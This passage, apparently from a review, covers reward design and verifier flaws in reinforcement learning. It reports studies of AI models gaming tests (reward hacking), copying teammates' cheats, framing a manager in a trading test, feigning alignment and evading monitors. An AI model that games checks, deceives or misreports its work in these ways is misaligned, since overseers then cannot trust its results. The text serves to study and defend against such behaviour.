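where α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference. The loss for a pair is near 0 when the returns agree strongly with the person and can never exceed 2. Under the usual method of learning from comparisons, the loss for a pair that disagrees grows with the difference, to about 100 when D is −100. A single mislabelled pair can therefore distort the usual method much more. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, rewards learned with Soft-TAC did as well as those from the usual method or better.

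### From objectives to weights

Soft-TAC needs someone to decide what the reward should measure. In a 2024 lecture, Knox said there were no best practices for this yet and sketched a possible procedure. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) turned the sketch into three steps they hope non-experts could follow.

The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For a car, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls because it saves money. The answers that need no further reason become the fundamental objectives, and the designer chooses a measure for each, such as trip duration in seconds. If an agent could cheat on one measure, Shi and Knox suggest adding others, so that cheating on all of them at once would require something close to the intended behaviour.

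Their example shows that this step still takes judgement. They measure collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), but a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian also scores badly on that measure.

The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a graph of which measures cause which others and assigns each measure a cost. The designer can leave out a measure if the reward already covers all of its causes. A standard algorithm finds the lowest-cost set that covers every measure.

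This can conflict with Knox's advice to reward outcomes, because it can replace an outcome with its causes. The final reward is a weighted sum, which may not capture how those causes combine to produce the outcome. For example, distance and speed determine how long a trip takes, but going at 100 km/h instead of 50 saves 6 minutes over 10 km and 12 minutes over 20 km. No fixed weight on speed can reproduce both savings.

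The last step sets the weights by asking people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose only time and money matter, and an hour is worth between $0 and $64 to a passenger. The program first asks whether the passenger would pay $32 to save an hour. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it to $1. With more measures, the possible weights form a many-sided region, and each answer cuts part of it away. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of measures.

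Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another, since each question covers only what is still undecided. But this also hides mistakes. Suppose an hour is worth $10 to the passenger, who accidentally accepts the first offer. The program then searches only between $32 and $64, so the passenger refuses the next five offers and the program settles on $32 to $33. Repeating a few early questions would reveal the mistake. The paper presents the method and its mathematics without an experiment, so nobody yet knows whether it helps non-experts write better rewards.

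### Asking a language model

A designer could also describe the task to a language model and ask it for a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how much the description matters in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, using the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators from Pan and colleagues' study, with two target rewards for each. They gave Gemini 3 either no description of the target, a realistic one of the kind a careful person might write, or a very detailed one written by another model that had seen the target's code. They then scored each generated reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares its ranking of 500 trajectories with the target's.

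More detail often didn't help. For the insulin reward that puts the patient's health first, the scores were 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. With three runs each, those differences are well within the noise. For a traffic reward equal to the average speed of all cars, the scores were 0.67, 0.94 and 1.00, in the same order.

The formulas suggest why. "Average speed" is a complete definition, but the insulin target transforms blood glucose with a curve that has three unusual constants. Even in the detailed description, this is only described as a non-linear transformation, so the model had to guess the curve's shape.

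Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose EARS, a method that first chooses what to measure and then fits the weights. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measures. The program then generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical COVID cases under a long lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two measures, to make the choice easier. Somebody says which outcome is better, and the program fits the weights to the answers.

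When a language model judged the pairs using the realistic description, EARS scored 0.85 on the health-first insulin reward, compared with 0.27 for asking directly for a reward. EARS did worse than asking directly on one of the traffic targets.

In other runs, the target reward judged the pairs. Those results are probably too favourable, because the researchers had to translate the target into the new measures and fitted that translation to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. No people have judged pairs yet, and it is unclear whether they could, since an invented outcome may be physically impossible and these runs used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. The researchers also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, so a loophole outside the 500 trajectories would not have lowered the score.

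### Automating trial and error

Other systems also alternate between training and revising, but a model makes the revisions. In Eureka (2023), a language model writes several reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one after reading statistics about the rewards. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model videos of the agents. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from the video, explains what went wrong and edits the code.

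In one task, a humanoid robot was instructed to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. An early reward produced an agent that always delivered the package, but by leaning on it with its torso. A separate model that rated how well videos matched the instruction gave this behavior 0.30 out of 1. The system detected the weak hand contact and changed the code so that moving the package earned reward only while both hands touched it. After further revisions, the rating reached 0.68. Eureka, which uses only numerical feedback, produced agents that threw the package.

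The table shows average results for 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. "Match" is the model's rating of the videos, and "success" is the benchmark's own test of whether the agent reached the goal.

| Reward written by | Tabletop match | Tabletop success | Humanoid match | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
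| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The comparison with people is not entirely fair on the humanoid tasks. The benchmark had no instructions for these tasks, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and whoever wrote the original rewards had never seen them. The ratings also come from GPT-4.1, while GPT-5 wrote and revised the rewards, and both are OpenAI models. If the two models misread videos in similar ways, faults that went undetected during revision would also go undetected in the ratings.

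The method takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training run. On the tabletop tasks, five rounds of four candidates, each trained for 50 million steps, add up to a billion steps per task. On two of these tasks, cutting the candidates per round from eight to one lowered the average match from 0.84 to 0.46.

Automated systems can also overfit a reward to one learning algorithm, because they keep whichever reward works best with it. Booth and colleagues' participants overfit in the same way. To save time, a system can start each round with the best agent from the previous round, so the final behaviour may depend on rewards that the system has since discarded. Before relying on the final reward, a designer should train a new agent on it from scratch, and then another with a different algorithm.

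## Does passing the tests mean the work is right?

A program can check that a package has reached its target by reading one position. Checking that software works is much harder, and a coding agent's reward often depends entirely on this check. A *verifier* is a program that examines an attempt and decides whether it earns reward. Some verifiers compare a final answer with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes others that run the attempt, for example by testing a program or checking a proof written in the language Lean.

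Verifiers are attractive because reward models are easy to exploit. Running tests takes little compute, and a confident tone doesn't change the result. Software projects also already come with tests, so developers can turn the projects' histories into thousands of training tasks.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, set the pattern for grading their work with tests. Each task pairs a bug report from a public project with the tests that the project's programmers added when they fixed the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that an attempt must pass both the tests that failed because of the bug and a set that already passed before the fix. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests.

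The programmers' own fix is the *reference solution*. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that people who build collections of training tasks usually check only that the reference solution passes the tests and the old code fails them. This check shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix earns it or that only correct fixes do. A wrong attempt that the verifier rewards is a *false pass*, and a correct attempt that it rejects is a *false fail*.

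### Small error rates on hard tasks

Suppose a model gets 5% of its attempts right, and the verifier passes 5% of the wrong attempts and fails 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 45 of those earn reward. Of the 950 wrong attempts, about 48 also earn reward. So about half the rewarded attempts are wrong, even though the verifier is correct on about 95% of all attempts.

Write p for the share of attempts that are right, a for the false-pass rate among wrong attempts and b for the false-fail rate among right ones. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

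$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-b)}$$

| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% |

The same verifier is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a correct first success matters most for training. GRPO gives its largest advantage to an attempt that is the only one in its group to pass. At a success rate of 5%, that attempt is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

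Training can still work under these conditions, because a right attempt earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one earns 0.05. *Checking the Checkers* shows that comparing attempts within a group scales the learning signal by

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

which is 0.85 here. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models errors in this way, as random flips of the verdict, and whether GRPO learns then depends on J. If J is negative, wrong attempts earn more on average than right ones.

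But errors in a test suite are systematic rather than random. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that weak tests accept the same wrong program every time the model writes it. Suppose that on one task the model writes a correct program 5% of the time and a particular wrong program 20% of the time, and the tests accept both. Both earn a reward of 1, so training makes both more common and does not favor the correct one.

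### A checklist for the task and its grader

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* after studying 17 benchmarks and earlier reports of their faults. They wrote it for people who measure agents, but a benchmark's score becomes a reward when someone trains on it.

The checklist separates two requirements. A task has *task validity* if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability that the task is meant to test. It has *outcome validity* if the grader reports success if and only if the agent has done the task. These are some of the checks, in simplified form:

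| Task validity | Outcome validity |
|---|---|
| The tools and online services work | Somebody has checked the tests and measured how much of the code they exercise |
| Each task starts without data from the last one | Repeated runs give the same result |
| The agent cannot reach the answers | The grader accepts every form of a correct answer |
| The environment stays the same after release | Guessing or listing every possible answer does not succeed |
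| An automatic solver shows that the task is possible | The grader looks for unwanted changes as well as wanted ones |

Another part of the checklist covers what developers should disclose about flaws they can't remove.

The best-known failure that Zhu and colleagues found is in τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The designers made 38% of the airline tasks impossible on purpose. A customer might ask to change a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should refuse. The grader counted such a task as solved if the database was unchanged at the end. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

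Zhu and colleagues list this case under both requirements, which makes sense because an agent can pass without knowing any ticket rules, and an unchanged database doesn't show that the agent correctly refused. A grader could also require the agent to tell the customer why the change is impossible.

Seven of the ten benchmarks assessed had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some faults inflated scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. This understated one agent's success rate on the browser tasks by 28 points.

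### Tests that accept wrong work

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often incorrect patches can pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for quality. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests that a fix should make pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and had it try to write patches that would pass without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the reference solution on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if at least one patch behaved differently from the reference.

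With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8% were, averaged over three runs. A hackability rate therefore means little unless the attacker is named.

The first figure would have been too high without the comparison. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, but that included three tasks where the attacker's only passing patches were the correct fix. Of the passing patches Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the reference fix, 31% matched it. The model had instructions to cheat, but the shortest passing patch for a small bug is often the real fix.

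The corrected rates may still be too high, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be valid. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. A model in training also doesn't see the reference, and without it Sonnet 5.5 could hack only 32.0% of the tasks. The 49 tasks come from two software projects, so the rates may not hold for other projects.

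An attack shows what the tests permit, but Rajan examined what tests had actually rewarded. He looked at 5,016 published runs that developers had kept because the patches passed the tests, and had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the reference, excluding identical ones, and 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the bug report.

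Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of the output. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. When a second model's review is included, the figure is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong, and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases.

Zhang and colleagues found a much higher share of false passes in SWE-Gym, another training set, where they made up about 26% of the distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers counted a patch as a false pass if it broke something the original code did correctly, even if the bug report didn't mention it, which may explain part of the difference. When two of them checked 15 of the patches they had flagged, one judged 10 wrong and the other 12, so the true share may be closer to a fifth.

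### Tests that reject correct work

False fails are at least as common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One test suite, for example, required a function whose name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three that the programmers had fixed together. The audit deliberately chose tasks likely to have faults, so its 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks are sound, the flawed ones make up 16% of the total.

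OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Automated review with a final human judgement flagged 200 tasks, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249. The engineers found that tests covering too little were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Models may therefore be worse at spotting tests that are likely to let wrong solutions pass than the overall totals suggest.

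Zhang and colleagues looked for false fails in SWE-Gym by having models from two companies examine every condition in the tests. When either model suspected a condition was unfair, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report but differed from the reference fix on that point. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected such a fix and the models considered it reasonable. By this standard, the tests for 55% of 2,001 tasks rejected correct work.

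Many tasks that look too hard may have tests that reject correct fixes. In a sample of 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts on 77. Of those 77 tasks, 74% had such a test, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. A designer who sees only failures on a task should therefore check its tests before looking for easier problems or better exploration.

Dropping the unsolved tasks removes many flawed tests but does little for training, since a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal under GRPO. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves have more influence, and about a fifth of the groups with mixed results came from them. One such task asked for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but its hidden test required an exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that passed reproduced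 the sentence, and four others failed only that test. Training then favoured reproducing the original wording, which had nothing to do with fixing the code.

### What the errors cost in training

Zhang's solo study tested whether false passes make the trained model worse. The experiment was preregistered, meaning its main questions and criteria were fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems. In one version, the model earned reward for passing each problem's original tests, about three per problem, and in the other it had to pass a separate set of about a hundred per problem.

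After 400 training steps, with five runs of each version, the model trained on the larger test sets was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points on new problems. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But the leaky tests had inflated the reward by 8.37 points during training.

False passes may have done little harm because the model was already making these errors before training. The share of rewards that went to false passes didn't grow during training, so the weak tests seem to have left old mistakes uncorrected without introducing new ones. Only about half of the false passes contained code that was definitely wrong. Many of the others failed the larger test set because that set was faulty.

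This is good evidence about small models, short problems and brief training, but larger models may behave differently, as the larger traffic agents did in Pan and colleagues' work.

False fails appear to do more harm. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on one benchmark and 2.7 points higher on another. Replacing the never-solved tasks with other unaudited tasks produced no such gain on average. The size of the benefit is uncertain with so few runs, and the results of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark.

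They also added tests that caught a quarter of the false passes, and detected no change in benchmark scores. But the benchmarks have false passes too, so their scores can't show whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches that pass. The scores also don't measure whether rewarded cheating affects a model's behaviour on other tasks.

### Repairing a verifier

A language model can write extra tests in seconds to catch false passes. When Rajan tried this, 65 of the 105 new tests that ran properly (61.9%) rejected the reference solution, so adding them unchecked would have replaced false passes with false fails.

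Using another model to judge whether each new test would block a particular wrong patch didn't help much. Of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could settle by running the code, only 31 were right. In one run, the model marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. It is more reliable to run the code and keep a new test only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Under this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

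Agents that work in a command-line terminal can do more than submit a patch, so they have more ways to interfere with their verifiers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 terminal tasks. Three leading models were told to earn the reward without doing the work, and couldn't see the verifier's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model judged which successes were cheating, and people who checked the first 49 tasks it flagged found no mistakes.

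To repair verifiers automatically, Zeng and colleagues first move the verifier into a separate sandbox and copy over only the files that it needs to grade. One model then attacks the verifier with its code in view, and another patches whatever weakness the attack reveals. A patch has to pass three checks before the next attack begins:

- A reviewer confirms that the patch doesn't weaken the tests or change the task.
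- Earlier legitimate solutions still pass.
- A model that sees only the task description can still solve it.

A relatively weak model made the repairs, and stronger ones tested the result. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks.

| Verifier | Ordinary attempts | Attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
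| After the full repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After repair without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The last row has the lowest attack rates, but it also blocks many ordinary attempts. A verifier that rejected everything would have no false passes, so a designer has to measure both false passes and false rejections after every repair. Even with the full loop, most attacks succeeded when the attacker could read the verifier.

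Repairs can also continue while a model trains. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They audited its attempts every one to three days and merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Some of the faults were:

| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed part of the answer | 60 |
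| A technical failure ended the attempt | 49 |
| The task was broken or the grader gave wrong scores | 34 |
| A constant answer, such as "error", earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agent used existing software for something it should have built | 15 |
| The agent could find the solution in files or online | 14 |

A crash caused by a technical failure is a false fail if the environment scores it as zero. Some ways of working lead to more crashes than others, so training may discourage them even when the work is good.

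Constant answers can be surprisingly profitable. In one environment the agent had to build a program interpreter, and one that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 attempts, 53 ended with exactly that score. If the task is to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, a designer can score

$$\text{share of valid accepted} + \text{share of invalid rejected} - 1$$

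Rejecting everything then earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Tossing a coin for each input also earns 0 on average, while perfect work earns 1.

Zarov and colleagues also found that when they closed one loophole, agents often used another. After they removed later fixes from the project histories in one environment, agents fetched the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

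### Five probes

A designer can find many of these faults before training by submitting a few attempts whose correct scores are known and by looking for answers the agent could copy.

| Probe | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| An empty attempt | No reward | The agent can earn reward by doing nothing |
| The reference solution | Full reward | The task or the grader is broken |
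| A second correct solution | Full reward | The tests require details that the task doesn't mention |
| A deliberately wrong solution | No reward | The tests check too little |
| A search for hidden answers | Nothing found | The agent can copy the answer |

**Testing an empty attempt** would have immediately revealed the flaw in the airline tasks. Zarov and colleagues extend this check to other trivial behaviour, such as always passing, always failing or giving one fixed answer, all of which should score about zero.

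**The reference solution** should pass several times in a row from a clean start, since a test that sometimes fails for no reason will also reject some correct attempts. Passing this probe is necessary but shows very little. SWE-bench-style collections already require it, yet over half of the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged still rejected correct fixes.

**A second correct solution** is more informative if its author works from the task description without seeing the reference solution. If the tests reject it, the designer can relax the tests or add the missing requirement to the description. Zhang and colleagues mostly added the requirement. On average, their model then solved each repaired task about two more times in eight attempts. One task went from no successes to seven after they added a single sentence. But only 184 of their 588 attempted repairs passed a new audit,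 so many such tasks may have to be dropped.

**The deliberately wrong solution** should look plausible, because even weak tests reject nonsense. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes wrong attempts with its training tasks, and these must score 0. One follows most of the instructions but breaks a stated rule, and another reports that a check passed when nobody ran it. Sampling the model before training is another good way to find plausible wrong solutions. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem this way and noted which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The problems with the most such solutions were largely the ones that rewarded false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

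One rejected attempt is little evidence about the false-pass rate, but the 3/N rule for counting early successes applies here too. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of those, and the designer wants at most one in ten rewarded attempts to be wrong. The false-pass rate must then be below about 0.53%. To be 95% confident of that, the designer needs to see the verifier reject about 570 wrong attempts and pass none. These attempts should come from many different tasks, since attempts at the same task tend to share mistakes.

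**The search for hidden answers** covers everything the agent can read, including files, project history, feedback messages and the internet. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from project histories.

Keeping the answers and the scoring away from the agent can prevent much of this. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents 12 scientific modelling tasks in their originally published form. On five of them, agents gamed the evaluation, for instance by using the test data to choose a model or by reporting only favourable results. Zhong and colleagues then cleaned up the tasks they used, hid the test data, and had separate agents compute the scores and audit the runs. The auditors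 flagged no gaming on the 25 tasks in the final set. The improvement can't be attributed to the separation alone, because many of the original tasks also had unclear metrics or incomplete scripts.

The probes need repeating as the model improves, because a stronger attacker in Rajan's audit more than doubled the number of tasks found to be hackable. Zarov and colleagues first discovered many kinds of fault by studying the agents' attempts rather than by reading the environments' code. In each audit, they examined the three highest-scoring attempts from every environment and looked for large clusters of attempts with identical scores.

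## What does a flawed reward teach, and is a sound one enough?

No set of probes finds every loophole, so some models will train on rewards that reinforce cheating. These models may keep cheating on similar tasks, and they can also start to misbehave on tasks unrelated to the loophole.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In one experiment they gave a language model hints about ways to cheat, then trained it on the company's own coding tasks, where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and, according to The Decoder, also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to other kinds, the effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

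Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They trained the models on programming problems with three known loopholes, and trained comparison models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. In one of their six tests, the model plays a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager turns out to have broken securities rules, and it could invent a violation.

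In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model framed the manager in 65% of trials. It rarely misbehaved on the other five tests, so its average across all six was only 12.8%. The comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so cheating may not explain the whole figure. The largest model barely changed when it learned to cheat from hints. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their models cheated consistently but did not always become misaligned.

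In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) saw a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The effect therefore isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but nobody can yet predict how large it will be in a new model.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented much of the damage without changing the reward, by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on their misalignment tests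 as models that had never learned to. They note, however, that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

One sentence permitting cheating can change how a model behaves, even when the reward and the cheating stay the same. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model learns to associate cheating with wider misconduct from its pretraining text, and that permission interrupts this association. Rewarding a cheat also rewards disobedience if the instructions forbid cheating, but not if they permit it. Consistent with this explanation, The Decoder reports that strict instructions against reward hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie.

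Permitting a model to cheat during training can also keep the cheating itself from carrying over to prompts that don't permit it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt while the training prompt invited it, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the invitation.

But a model given permission to misbehave during training can later misbehave on other tasks when the same cue appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later asked it unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included that instruction, and none were when it included either of two similarly worded but harmless instructions. The model learned from written examples, not by reinforcement learning, so the rate may differ when a model is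 trained with rewards.

Safety training can hide misconduct in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues report that in Anthropic's study, safety training on conversations removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A designer should therefore test a model in situations that resemble its training tasks as well as in conversation.

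Relying on what a model says about cheating is also unwise. Jose and Stastny tried to permit reward hacking in advance by training their model on about 56,000 invented documents that described it as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then supported this view, even in debate. Yet after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

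### One accepted cheat among many agents

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose models stayed fixed. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

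Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that submissions passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

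Once an agent had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, it cheated 94% of the time. One example was enough to change the behaviour of several models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

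A low rate of cheating among lone agents therefore doesn't mean that cheating will be rare in a team. If 16 agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If that cheat passes the tests, most of the other agents may copy it in the next round.

Rejecting a cheat does not reliably stop other agents from cheating, because they can still see from it how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions carried no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

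The habit lasted mainly within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% if it was labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In a team of agents, a false pass rewards one wrong attempt and also gives the other agents an example to follow.

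### Which attempts to audit

Hidden tests and other strong checks are often too slow or expensive to run on every training attempt. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how to use a limited number of them. In their set-up, a weak check scores every attempt and a strong one re-examines some of those that pass.

The choice of attempts matters because GRPO reinforces a pass more strongly when fewer others in its group pass. If k of the K attempts in a group pass the weak check and the rest all earn the same lower reward, each pass has an advantage of

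$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

| Passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. These groups also tend to come from hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be false.

The reward for a caught cheat matters too. In one of their environments, a pass earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose four attempts in a group of 16 cheat and the other 12 fail. If the audit lowers the cheats' rewards to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If it lowers them to −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, each cheat's advantage is −1.68 instead of the +1.68 it would have been without the audit, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

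The experiment started with a 4-billion-parameter model that was already cheating in about a quarter of its attempts, and up to a third of the passes were audited. When the groups with the fewest passes were audited first, cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty but groups audited in random order, 36% to 52% of attempts late in training were cheats, more than at the start. The targeted audits also used about half as many strong checks, because fewer attempts passed once the cheating had nearly stopped.

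The method depends on a reliable strong check, since correct work that fails an audit would now receive a severe penalty. Targeted audits also can't show how common cheating is overall, because they oversample the groups where it is likely. A designer who wants to know the overall rate should reserve some audits for randomly chosen passes.

### Penalties from a monitor

Even when a task has no strong check, a designer may be able to recognise signs of cheating. A *monitor* looks for these signs, and the designer can subtract reward when it flags them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried this in three environments, where a model could cheat by replacing the test program in a coding task, agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, or padding a biography with invented facts. They ran every experiment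 ten times.

The experiments in the coding environment used two kinds of monitor, a language model that judged the answers and a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in cheating. For comparison, the experiments also used simulated monitors, which gave the true labels with some flipped at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones whose measured accuracy was the same or higher.

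The simulated monitors made random errors, but the real ones, like weak tests, consistently missed certain kinds of cheat, which training then favoured. A designer should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each known kind of cheat.

Whether a penalty deters cheating also depends on what honest work earns. Let d be the chance that the monitor catches a cheat, a the reward for an undetected cheat, c the reward for a caught one and h the expected reward for an honest attempt. Cheating pays better when

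$$(1-d)\,a + d\,c > h$$

If an undetected cheat earns a = 1, a flagged attempt earns c = 0, and the monitor catches 70% of cheats, then cheating earns 0.3 on average. If an honest success also earns 1, honest attempts earn more than cheating only on problems that the model solves more than 30% of the time. This may explain why Wong and colleagues found less cheating when they added easier problems, with or without a monitor. Lowering c to −1 reduces the average reward for cheating to −0.4, but it also lowers the reward for honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake.

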